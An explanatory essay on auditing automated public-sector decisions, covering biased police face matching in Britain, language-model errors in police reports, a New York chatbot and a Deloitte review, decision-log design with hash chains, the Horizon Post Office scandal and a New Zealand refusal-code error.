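In Britain, the campaigner Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live face matching in the street. The force's cameras compared every passing face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. Officers used the system at about 50 events between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Bridges, who was not on a watchlist, said the cameras had captured him twice in Cardiff.

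The Court of Appeal ruled for him in August 2020 on three of his five grounds. The court's *Press Summary* (2020) explains that the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The police had not adequately assessed the effects on privacy or taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

But the court found that the system's use was proportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. It did not ban live face matching, and it noted no clear evidence of bias in this software.

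The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) includes accuracy figures for the force's face-matching system. In about a year of deployments, the system produced 290 alerts, of which 208 were wrong and 82, or 28 per cent, were correct. Only a tiny share of passers-by set off a false alert. On one day in a Cardiff shopping street, eight of the system's ten alerts were correct, leading to two arrests.

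The alerts about women were wrong 82 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for men. Many of the false alerts about women involved two people on the watchlist whose features were so ordinary that they matched many other people's.

A police officer who studied the alerts reported no sign of bias. White people accounted for 98 per cent of the correct alerts and 98.5 per cent of the false ones, but these percentages don't show whether error rates differed by race, because they leave out how many people of each race walked past. Suppose 9,900 white people and 100 Black people walk past, and the system wrongly flags 198 of the white people and 3 of the Black people. White people then account for 98.5 per cent of the false alerts, but the error rate is 2 per cent for white people and 3 per cent for Black people.

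The police could not calculate the real rates without knowing the ethnicity of everyone who walked past without causing an alert, and the system deleted those faces immediately to protect privacy. The manufacturer would not release details of the photographs it had used to train the software. The judges accepted that it might have commercial reasons, but ruled that the police still had to satisfy themselves about bias. An officer checked each alert before anyone acted on it, but this was not enough, because people also make mistakes in recognising strangers.

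### Britain's national photograph database

A controlled test can measure bias without keeping the faces of passers-by, because the testers know who everyone is. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, a government measurement institute, tested NeoFace, the software family that South Wales Police had used. Computer Weekly reports that false matches rose when the match threshold was lowered, and that they affected significantly more Black people than white or Asian people.

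The laboratory later found a much larger problem in another system. British police can compare a suspect's image with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. In 2023–24 London's Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 such searches and Police Scotland ran 3,813, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner.

The results, which became public in December 2025, give the rate at which the system returned false matches at a low threshold. A news report in the AI Incident Database lists them:

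| Person in the search image | False match rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The figure of 5.5 per cent depends on the share of women in the test, which must have been about half. If 85 per cent of the Black suspects in real searches were men, the combined rate would be 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 9.9 = 1.8 per cent, but the rate for Black women would still be almost 10 per cent.

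Police could have reduced the problem by raising the threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied against a more accurate version because it gave them fewer potential suspects. Their concern was real, since a higher threshold also misses some offenders, but they chose to keep a setting under which innocent Black and Asian people were far more likely than innocent white people to come up as suspects.

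Police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024, according to DESIblitz, a news website. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, heard of it more than a year later. Its deputy head called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

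The policing minister, Sarah Jones, called face matching the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office had bought a new algorithm by December 2025 and said it showed "no statistically significant" bias in tests. That result is encouraging, but a small test can miss a real difference, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people from each group took part. The government was consulting that month on a law specifically for police face matching.

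### Correcting errors that nobody hears about

The British families whose child benefit stopped in 2025 received a letter, and thousands of them replied that they had never emigrated. People on a police list usually receive no letter and have no decision to appeal, so a low number of complaints proves very little. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General found only one complaint that clearly arose because someone had been selected for LASER, but only half of the areas it visited sent letters to the people they had selected.

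The police have a good reason for some of this secrecy, because a guilty suspect who learns of a match may flee or destroy evidence. That reason no longer applies once the police have closed the case or ruled the person out.

When people aren't notified, errors come to light mainly through criminal defence, inspections and lawsuits. A defence lawyer can challenge a match only if the police disclose it. In Detroit, police must now give the prosecutor their reports in any case that leads to charges. Someone whom officers question and release without charge gets no such report. Inspectors can examine a whole programme, but in Chicago and Los Angeles they arrived years after the programmes had started. Bridges had the support of Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, and could sue over the system without having to show that it had mistaken him for someone else.

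The Los Angeles police proposed telling people that they were on the chronic offender list and allowing them to appeal, but the department scrapped the programme a month after the audit.

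## What changes when the tool is a language model?

A risk list gives police a score and a face search gives them a photograph, but a language model produces text that an official can paste into a report. Readers of the report then can't tell which facts the official established and which the model made up, or "hallucinated", because both read like the results of someone's enquiries. A doubtful face match, by contrast, comes with a similarity score.

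It is also harder to find everyone affected by these errors. When the outdated threshold cost Dana, the invented claimant, $25 a fortnight, her agency could find everyone else it had underpaid by searching for people with earnings in a certain range. A language model may put a false sentence in one claimant's file and summarise the next file correctly, so an agency that discovers one error may have to reread all the other files to find the rest.

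### Why running it again proves little

A language model can produce different answers to the same prompt (the instructions and material put into it) because the software usually picks each next word at random from the likelier ones. Once two answers differ by one word, they can continue in different directions.

Suppose a model inserts the same false statement in one of every 20 summaries of a file. An auditor who runs the prompt ten more times has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing the statement. She would need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, whereas a single run of Dana's formula was enough to confirm what the software had done.

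An agency can make the answers more repeatable by setting the software to choose the most likely word every time. But agencies often rent the model from a company that can update or withdraw it without telling them. The auditor would then be testing a different model from the one the official used.

### What an agency has to keep

Suppose an official asks a model to summarise an 80-page disability claim. The system, like many of its kind, first searches the file for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The official's report then states that the claimant can walk a mile, although her doctor wrote last month that she can't. The mistake could have entered at several points, and checking each one would require a different record.

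| Record to keep | Error it could expose |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including standing instructions | The instructions asked only for what the claimant can do |
| The passages the search retrieved | The search found a letter from before her accident |
| The model's version and settings | The vendor had replaced the model the day before |
| The first draft | The model misread the doctor's letter |
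| The official's edits | The official changed "100 metres" to "a mile" |

If the agency keeps only the final report, it can learn from the doctor's letter that the sentence is false, but it can't tell whether to retrain the official, repair the search or stop using the model. If it keeps everything, it must protect the copies of sensitive records in the prompts and drafts, and may have to disclose them.

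### The football match that never took place

In November 2025, supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend their team's match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. West Midlands Police had recommended giving them no tickets. In its report to the city's Safety Advisory Group, the force cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United, which Firstpost describes as nonexistent.

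The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a committee of MPs that the force did not use AI. He blamed the mistake on "one individual doing one Google search", according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. In January 2026 he wrote to the same committee that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he had repeatedly denied the use of AI weeks earlier. Guildford said he had believed his first account and had learned otherwise only the previous Friday.

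If he is right, the head of the force went weeks without knowing which program had produced a sentence in the force's report. He could have found out from a saved copy of the prompt and the answer. But a list of past fixtures would have been enough to catch the error.

Jacques (2026), in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, reports that Andy Cooke, the head of the police inspectorate, concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's recommendation. This tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes helps explain why nobody checked the match Copilot had made up, which fitted the case for a ban. The match was only one part of that case, so the error doesn't settle whether the ban was justified. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports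 that the force suspended the tool.

### New York's chatbot for businesses

In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules, as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. Journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in 2024. It told landlords how to discriminate against tenants who paid with housing vouchers and told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot*, although both practices are illegal.

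The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reported that the city kept the chatbot online after the tests. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had discussed the risk at a panel, where he said, "That can't happen to government," after mentioning an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit.

The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would end the chatbot to save money. He put its cost at around half a million dollars, though building its foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000. His office had no date for taking it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), but VICE reported soon afterwards that he had ended it. He had called the chatbot "functionally unusable" while blaming his predecessor for a $12 billion budget gap, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s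 government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (July 2026).

A restaurant owner who took her staff's tips on the chatbot's advice would have nothing to appeal against, because the city had made no decision about her, but her workers could still claim their money. To prove what the city had told her, she would need a record of the conversation. An inspector could type in her question a month later and get the right answer, even if the chatbot had given her the wrong one. The city would also struggle to warn everyone else who had received the same advice, because it would have to find every conversation about tips, however it was worded, and check each answer.

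### Deloitte's false references

The consulting firm Deloitte used a language model in a report on an automated welfare system. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the firm in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system behind the 985 unlawful cancellations of income support. The report appeared in July 2025. Emails released by the department show that in August a welfare academic noticed references that looked wrong and told a journalist.

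Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter of 2 September that the department had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff had also used generative AI for what the firm called publishing tasks. They gave it a summary of the *Amato* case, which had helped end Robodebt, and asked for a shorter one. They also gave it the list of sources and the draft footnotes, and told it to complete the citations in the required style.

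In the second task, a model can complete a citation by making up a plausible title, year or page number. The four works the journalist asked about included two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford and an article attributed to Terry Carney, the tribunal member who had ruled against Robodebt in 2017. Deloitte confirmed that the AI tools had introduced errors, and its own review then found more. A simple program could have caught many of these errors by checking that every title in the finished footnotes also appeared in the original list.

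Deloitte gave two accounts of its checks that are hard to reconcile. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its policies but missed some errors. On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". A dated record of who checked which footnotes would have shown which account was accurate.

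Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, about 22 per cent, according to the Australian Greens' account of a Senate hearing, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Finance officials admitted at the hearing that they had learned of the errors from the press. The employment department published a corrected report in October 2025 and replaced it with another on 3 February 2026, according to its page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

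The department had commissioned the review to find out whether its system followed the law. Few readers could check Deloitte's analysis of the computer code, so most could judge its quality only by the parts of the review they could check, such as the references. A false footnote does not prove that Deloitte misread the code, but it gave these readers a reason to doubt the analysis.

### Police reports without a first draft

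Draft One, a product of the American company Axon, writes police reports from the audio recorded by officers' body cameras. Software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer then edits the narrative and signs a statement that it is accurate.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights organisation, investigated Axon's report-writing software, Draft One, in July 2025. The software then deleted its draft when the officer closed the window, so if a report contained a false statement, nobody could tell whether the officer or the software had written it. An Axon manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Prosecutors may have to give relevant records to the defence, and deleting the drafts spares them that work.

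Another Axon employee argued that an officer using a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that such an officer is the only author, while a Draft One report begins as text generated by someone else's product. That answer is convincing, because if a colleague who had only listened to the recording wrote the first version of an officer's statement, a defence lawyer would want to see it.

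When Australian police tested an AI report-writing tool on a past case, its draft about someone with a hidden firearm stated that the person had "previously made threats against (a woman's) life". According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that". *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) takes the example from an ABC News report. The police found the error because they were running a test. In a live case, it might have influenced a decision about bail.

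California responded with a law, SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The law's text, reproduced in the AI legislation database AGORA as *California SB 524*, requires a police report that an officer has written partly or wholly with AI to carry a notice saying so and naming the program. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage the program used.

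Axon then planned to release a setting in December 2025 that stores the original draft. The setting is off by default and available only in the United States (Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, 2026, revised in May), so the product still leaves gaps in the record, as does the law.

| Record | Does SB 524 require it? | Does Draft One keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer typed or dictated for the draft | No | No, only whether there was any |
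| Footage used | Yes, its identity | Yes, its identification number |
| Model version | No, only the program's name | Not among the log entries in the guide |
| First draft | Yes | Only if the agency turns the setting on |
| Successive edits | No | No |

Anyone with the first draft and the signed report can compare them to see what changed, so the missing edits are a less serious gap than the officer's missing notes. Before writing the narrative, Draft One prompts the officer for extra details and works them in. Suppose the first draft includes the claim that a suspect "reached for his waistband", but nobody said this on the recording. The stored draft would be the same whether the officer typed it or the model made it up.

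An agency can also break the law by choosing the wrong combination of settings. One option deletes a stored draft when the agency deletes the footage it came from, which may be years before the agency deletes the report. Axon warns agencies not to use this option if they must keep reports longer than footage.

Some of EFF's other criticisms are out of date. In 2025, police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not produce a list of their Draft One reports. The sheriff in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a few months only because each contained a searchable disclosure. The current guide describes a usage report that covers all users.

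As further safeguards, Axon lets agencies require officers to change a minimum of 10 to 40 per cent of the words, though the software counts moving a sentence as a change. Agencies can also have the software add absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. These settings make it harder to submit a draft unread, but an officer who deletes the absurd sentences may still overlook a believable error, such as a threat that nobody made.

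SB 524 defines AI as software that drafts reports from body or vehicle cameras, or from an officer's dictation, so it probably doesn't apply to an officer who types notes into a general chatbot. It also covers only state and local agencies. In federal litigation over immigration enforcement in Chicago, a judge questioned agents' credibility after learning that at least one had used ChatGPT to prepare a use-of-force report, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*.

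Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, wants agencies to be able to prove how an officer produced a report, according to Police1. "The software does not testify," he told police chiefs. Some authorities have avoided the problem by refusing the technology. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, said they would not accept AI-assisted narratives, and a December 2025 memo barred San Diego police officers from using AI to write reports (Police1, *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*).

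### Could AI make government easier to inspect?

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could help outsiders understand what agencies do. Modern government needs experts, but courts, legislators and the public find experts' decisions hard to follow. American law responded by making agencies keep records and give reasons, but the paperwork then became another barrier to understanding. When the United States revised one limit on air pollution, the process took three years, attracted 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page introduction to the rule.

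A legislator's aide could use a language model to question such a record in ordinary English, for example by asking which assumptions a cost estimate depends on. The model could also explain to a claimant why the agency refused her claim, what further evidence would help and when her appeal is due. Caputo values this most for people who can't afford a lawyer.

This might have helped in the Robodebt case. If the tribunal had published its rulings against income averaging, an advocate with a language model could have found the pattern quickly and checked it by reading the rulings the model cited. Caputo accepts that AI cannot make legislators want to supervise an agency. It also cannot make an agency want to know about its own errors.

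Agencies that use AI would have to keep a new kind of record, which Caputo calls a Model and System Dossier. It would describe what each system does, how much freedom officials have to depart from its output, where its data came from, how accurate it is for different groups, how it has changed and who is responsible for it. If an agency followed set auditing standards and obtained independent confirmation, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. Anyone affected could still challenge the system by identifying a specific flaw.

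The agency would also have to give notice when it changed a model in a way that significantly affected results. Caputo counts a change in the reasons behind decisions as significant even if the totals stay the same. Suppose an agency tests an update on 1,000 past claims. Each model refuses 300, but the new one approves 60 people the old one refused and refuses 60 the old one approved. The refusal rate is still 30 per cent, so the agency can find the change only by comparing individual claims. It would first have to run the old model twice to see how many decisions change by chance. If 20 claims switch each way without an update, some of the 60 are due to chance.

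The dossier mainly documents the system, so it is of limited use to an individual claimant. Even if an audit correctly found that 98 per cent of a model's summaries were accurate, a claimant whose summary contains a false sentence would need the prompt, the retrieved passages and the draft from her own case. Caputo proposes that agencies document what they can reconstruct about individual decisions, but an agency could comply by recording that it can reconstruct very little. If a court then presumed the system was sound, her position would be harder unless the agency also had to keep the record of her case.

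### When the stated reason is not the real one

If an official refuses a claim and writes down why, a language model can put the notes into plain English, and anyone can compare the two texts. But if the model itself recommended the refusal, asking it for a reason produces more text, which may not reflect what drove the decision. Caputo calls an explanation that fails to do so a "hallucinated rationale". It might cite evidence that isn't in the file, or real evidence that made no difference.

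Caputo recommends checking the citations against the file, which would expose evidence that doesn't exist. To detect real evidence that made no difference, he suggests testing the explanation against the system's behaviour in similar cases. Suppose a model recommends refusing a claim because two payslips are missing. The agency runs the claim 100 times as it stands, and the model recommends refusal 95 times. With the payslips added, it still recommends refusal 93 times out of 100, so they can't have mattered much. If changing only the claimant's postcode cuts the refusals to 20, the recommendation probably depended largely on the postcode.

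The test works only if somebody thinks to check the postcode and the agency has the original prompt and access to the same model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn. Even then, the result shows how the model usually behaves, which may differ from what it did in the run that led to the refusal.

Caputo points out that officials also invent reasons afterwards, and that the people overseeing them cannot read their thoughts either. He adds, fairly, that critics should compare a model's rate of false statements with that of people doing the same work. A tribunal can question an official about a refusal, but it cannot ask him to decide the same claim 100 times with one fact changed and no memory of earlier attempts. An agency can do this with a model, provided it has kept the record and still has access to the same version.

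## What must a log record so that a decision can be checked later?

A record is good enough if someone not involved in a decision can use it to find out what the agency did, whether that was right and how to dispute it. Many audit logs fall short because their entries, such as "payment suspended, 12 March", give the date but not the reason.

### A record of one suspended payment

In an invented example, Elena, an office cleaner, receives £90 a week to help with her rent. The agency that pays her gives every claim a fraud score. A claim gets 40 points if the payroll figure is more than 10 per cent above the earnings the claimant declared, 15 points for each change of address in the past year, and 20 points if the claim is less than six months old. Claims with 70 points or more go to an official, who may suspend the payment while making enquiries. An official suspended Elena's payment on 12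 March.

| Field | Entry in Elena's record | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | Declared February earnings: £620 (web form, 2 March). Payroll earnings: £1,240 (tax office file, 9 March). One change of address (housing register). Claim opened 4 December | Whether the £1,240 was already wrong when it reached the agency |
| Model version | Score 3.2, in use since 1 February | Whether the same facts would have produced the same score in March |
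| Output | 75 points | Whether a replay gives the original result |
| Threshold | 70 points, lowered from 80 on 10 March | Why 75 points led to a check, when it would not have a week earlier |
| Official and action | Officer 417 opened the case at 10:02, viewed only the score summary and suspended payment at 10:04 | Whether a person looked at any evidence |
| Reasons | "Undeclared earnings of £620 in February" | Which of the three facts Elena has to answer |
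| Notice | Letter sent to her online account on 12 March, copy attached | When her time to respond began, and what she knew |
| Route of challenge | Internal review within 30 days, then the tribunal | Whether the agency told her the right place and deadline |

To replay the decision, a reviewer applies version 3.2 to the stored inputs and gets 40 + 15 + 20 = 75 points, the same as in March, so the software followed its rule. The reviewer opens the payroll file and finds that Elena's employer reported one payment of £620 twice, with the same date and reference number. Without the duplicate, her earnings match what she declared and her score is 35, so her claim should not have reached an official.

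The log must store copies of the inputs the software used at the time. If the agency kept only a link to its live database, and the employer removed the duplicate in April, a replay in May would give 35 points. The reviewer might then blame a software fault, or accuse the official of suspending a claim that nobody had flagged.

A small experiment with software rules supports recording more than a list of events. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, compared two kinds of record for programs that decide whether to allow a change to a computer system. An ordinary log was enough to answer two of six audit questions. The fuller record, which included the rules applied and the options rejected, was enough to answer all six and to reconstruct every decision. But Chernov chose the questions and designed the fuller record, and the rules were simple enough to apply without human judgment.

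### Records from before the first claim

Elena's record doesn't explain why a new claim is worth 20 points, because someone chose that number before she applied. Cobbe and colleagues therefore divide the life of a system into four stages and ask what an agency should record at each. They call a system "reviewable" if those records let someone assess the whole process.

The idea comes from English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision usually asks whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and avoided any appearance of bias, not whether the result was right. Reviewers can check a model in much the same way by looking at the facts its designers chose, the data they trained it on and the information the official saw, even if they can't follow the model's internal calculations.

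| Stage | Examples of what to record | A question about Elena's case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, legal basis, assessment of risks, contracts | Did anyone check that the law allows suspension before an enquiry? |
| Model building | Sources of data, how staff cleaned them, options rejected, test results | Why do new claims get 20 points? |
| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, what the official saw and did, what followed | Did the official open the payroll file? |
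| Investigation | Audits, their findings, repairs, who received which records | Had an earlier audit found duplicate payments? |

Technical logs usually cover only the third stage. In the Robodebt scheme, anyone with the tax figure could have repeated the averaging and got the same debt. The evidence that the debt was unlawful was in legal advice from 2014, before the scheme started. The log of a suspended British child benefit payment would not record that officials at a workshop had dropped the payroll check months earlier.

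Cobbe and colleagues stress that records must show what happens in practice, which often differs from the manual. They also advise against recording everything, because investigators may be unable to find the important entries among millions. An agency should choose information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people likely to need it. A tribunal needs the reason for Elena's suspension more than a list of every database query.

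### Can a stranger use the record?

The reviewability framework helps an agency decide what to collect but does not specify the format of each record. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a test for the record of a single decision. The record must be true, and a reader who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to explain, bound, re-derive and challenge the decision.

Bounding a decision means working out how far anyone may rely on it. For example, Elena's payment is suspended for an enquiry, but nobody has found that she committed fraud. If another agency refuses her a loan because it sees the word "suspended", it has read too much into the decision.

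Brandes breaks the four uses down into ten questions. He justifies each by removing its answer and asking which use then becomes impossible.

1. What did someone assert, and who asserted it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What status resulted, where does it apply and for how long?
7. What does the status not establish?
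8. What must remain true for it to hold?
9. Can someone re-derive the decision, and which parts can't they repeat?
10. Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds?

Elena's record looked thorough but fails on at least three of these: it has no end date for the suspension, no statement that fraud remains unproven, and no condition for restarting the payment. The missing condition matters most in practice. If the record stated that the suspension depended on the payroll discrepancy, the agency could search for every suspension that should end when an employer corrects its figures.

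Brandes tested how much a computer can check by itself. He wrote three synthetic records, about a label in a dataset, permission to publish an image and a change to a clinical trial. He then made 164 copies with one defect each. A standard check of the records' structure rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, which had blank answers, missing specialist fields or contradictions between their parts. It even accepted a record in which all 19 fields for answering the ten questions were empty.

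He then added three stricter checks, which caught the remaining defects, as he had designed them to. Because he wrote the records, the defects and the checks, the result of 51 out of 164 can't be used to estimate how often such checks would find faults in an agency's files. But a single blank record that passes is enough to show that a record can meet the format's rules and still be useless.

Two further records passed all four checks. In the first, Brandes had falsely rewritten a split vote as unanimous, which a reader could not detect without another source. The second accurately recorded a wrong decision. It was still useful, because a reader could find the error by applying the stated rule to the listed evidence.

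Brandes's only real records were 25 public statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted a user's post or offer. Eighteen of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled a required field with the French word for "empty". A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, but no independent person repeated the work, and 23 of the statements came from a single day. The sample is too small, and online platforms are too different from government, to show how well benefits agencies explain their decisions.

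### How a hash chain reveals a later change

After Elena complains, an official might want to change the log entry "viewed only the score summary" to "checked the payroll file". A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, written H, which turns any text into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. With a good function, changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one.

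In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

A toy version calculates each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the new record and keeping the last three digits. The starting fingerprint is 1. The records are three fraud scores, and someone later changes the first from 75 to 65.

| Entry | Original record | Original fingerprint | Altered record | New fingerprint |
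|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 82 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 | 35 | 609 | 35 | 539 |
| 3 | 90 | 353 | 90 | 863 |

The change to the first entry alters every later fingerprint, so an auditor who kept the number 353 would notice. This toy function is easy to defeat, so real systems use much stronger ones, such as SHA-256, which *Auditable Agents* (2026) mentions in connection with audit records for AI models.

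The auditor needs to have kept a copy of the last fingerprint, because a person who controls the whole log can alter the first entry, recalculate the fingerprints and present a consistent chain. The agency should therefore send the latest fingerprint to an outside body, perhaps every night. This costs almost nothing and reveals no personal data, since the fingerprint is only a short string.

A chain of fingerprints protects entries only after they are written. If the official records 65 instead of 75, the software calculates correct fingerprints for the wrong number. If she never records the first decision, the chain begins with the second and shows no gap.

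### Why someone else must also keep a record

Suppose Elena's agency claims that an official checked the payslips before every suspension, and offers its log as proof. The log lists two suspensions, both with a proper check. These may have been the only suspensions, or there may have been a third that nobody checked or logged.

The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. If she confirms the agency's claim, she will be wrong in the second case, where an entry is missing. Zhao (2026) proves this for software agents in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, but the argument applies to any organisation that keeps the only log of its own actions. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they protect only the entries that were recorded.

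Zhao also cites a recent experiment with software that keeps a log of its own operation. The researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

An agency can find many missing entries by comparing its decision log with a record it doesn't control. If the bank that pays Elena's benefit reports 500 stopped payments in March and the log has 480 suspensions, 20 need an explanation. The comparison proves only that payments stopped, so the agency needs a separate record to show whether anyone checked the payslips in the other 480 cases.

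The proof applies only if the second log is accurate and outside the agency's control, so two databases run by the same team would not qualify. Confirming a claim such as "we always check" also takes more evidence than refuting it, because one authenticated suspension without a check is enough to refute it, while confirming it requires evidence about every suspension.

If part of the log is lost, Zhao would report that the claim cannot be decided and treat the loss as a separate failing. That is sensible for an auditor, but a tribunal still has to decide whether Elena gets her money. Since the agency, not Elena, controlled the log, it would be fair for the agency to bear the consequences of the loss.

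### Horizon: the log that defendants needed

Sub-postmasters run local British post offices under contract. From 1999, Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, calculated how much cash each branch should have. If a fault made Horizon count a £1,000 cash delivery twice, the expected total would be £1,000 too high, and the branch would appear to have lost money it had never received.

The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters cover such shortfalls and prosecuted many who could not explain them. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's article *Technology in disputes* (2025).

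Fujitsu kept an archive, known as the audit data, of the transactions at each branch. An investigator could have used it to trace a shortfall to a particular entry. But sub-postmasters could not search the archive themselves, and the Post Office had to request extracts from Fujitsu. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it found that in many cases the Post Office had not obtained these extracts.

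Even the archive could not always show who had made an entry. For years the Post Office denied that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely. In *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found in December 2019 that Fujitsu staff could do so without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that some of the entries they inserted could look like his own. A hash chain would have protected such an entry from later changes, but it would not have corrected the false impression of who had made it. To identify the author, the defence would have needed to see a separate log of Fujitsu's access.

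The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026). Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

### The presumption that computers work

The law of evidence had made it harder to challenge Horizon. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. Computer Weekly explains that Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, a law reform body, recommended that courts presume a computer had worked correctly unless there was explicit evidence otherwise. Mayer Brown notes that civil courts lost a similar safeguard in 1995 but never adopted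 the presumption.

A defendant needs evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, and in the Horizon cases Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records containing that evidence. A court that presumed the system was reliable also had less reason to order the system's owner to search for errors.

In January 2025, the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. One possibility was to exclude certain kinds of digital evidence from the presumption. The Ministry of Justice worried that cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device had worked, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. This concern is reasonable for routine evidence, such as the time on a text message, but much weaker for an accounting system whose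 balance is the main proof that a crime took place.

In its press release on the consultation, the UK government blamed the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said a new rule would not stop people from misleading a court. But it accepted that a change could help defendants question computer evidence and put more responsibility on the party supplying it. Both points are right, because the sub-postmasters needed both the audit data and a rule that gave prosecutors a reason to examine it.

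The consultation has closed, but the presumption that computer evidence is reliable remains. In a House of Lords debate on 10 March 2026, a member complained that the Victims and Courts Bill "leaves in place the absurdity" of this presumption, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The member asked the minister to pursue the matter through the rules of both criminal and civil procedure.

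The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to a software fault in the English court and tribunal service that lost, overwrote or hid evidence, and to a cover-up of the fault.

### Six years under the wrong refusal code

In New Zealand, people who cannot afford groceries can ask the Ministry of Social Development for an emergency food grant. 1News' *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* (2026) reports, from official documents, that officials recorded more than 8,000 refusals between 2020 and 2026 under a code meaning that food was "not an essential need". The ministry called this an administrative error, explaining that some refusal codes apply only to certain payments and that staff had picked the wrong one.

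The ministry put the error rate at 0.094 per cent of 8.5 million applications, but only a refusal can have a wrong refusal code. It says it approved 94 to 96 per cent of applications each year, which implies roughly 340,000 to 510,000 refusals over the period. The wrong code therefore appeared in about one refusal in 50, some 20 times the rate the ministry gave.

A wrong code can misdirect an appeal. Newshub's *Ministry of Social Development clarifies food is 'essential'* (2021) describes an applicant, whom it calls Grace, who asked for $20 for food. An official refused by telephone, telling her she had spent her last two grants on vet bills instead of food. The letter that followed gave a different reason, that food was not essential. If Grace had appealed against the letter, she could easily have shown that food was essential without answering the objection that had led to the refusal.

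Her case should have alerted the ministry in April 2021, but staff used the code more often over time. The Spinoff's *Ministry apologises after beneficiary told food not an essential need* reports that in January 2026 the ministry apologised to a student who had received a similar letter and said it was reminding staff to select the correct reasons. Removing the code from the menu for food grants would have been more reliable than a reminder.

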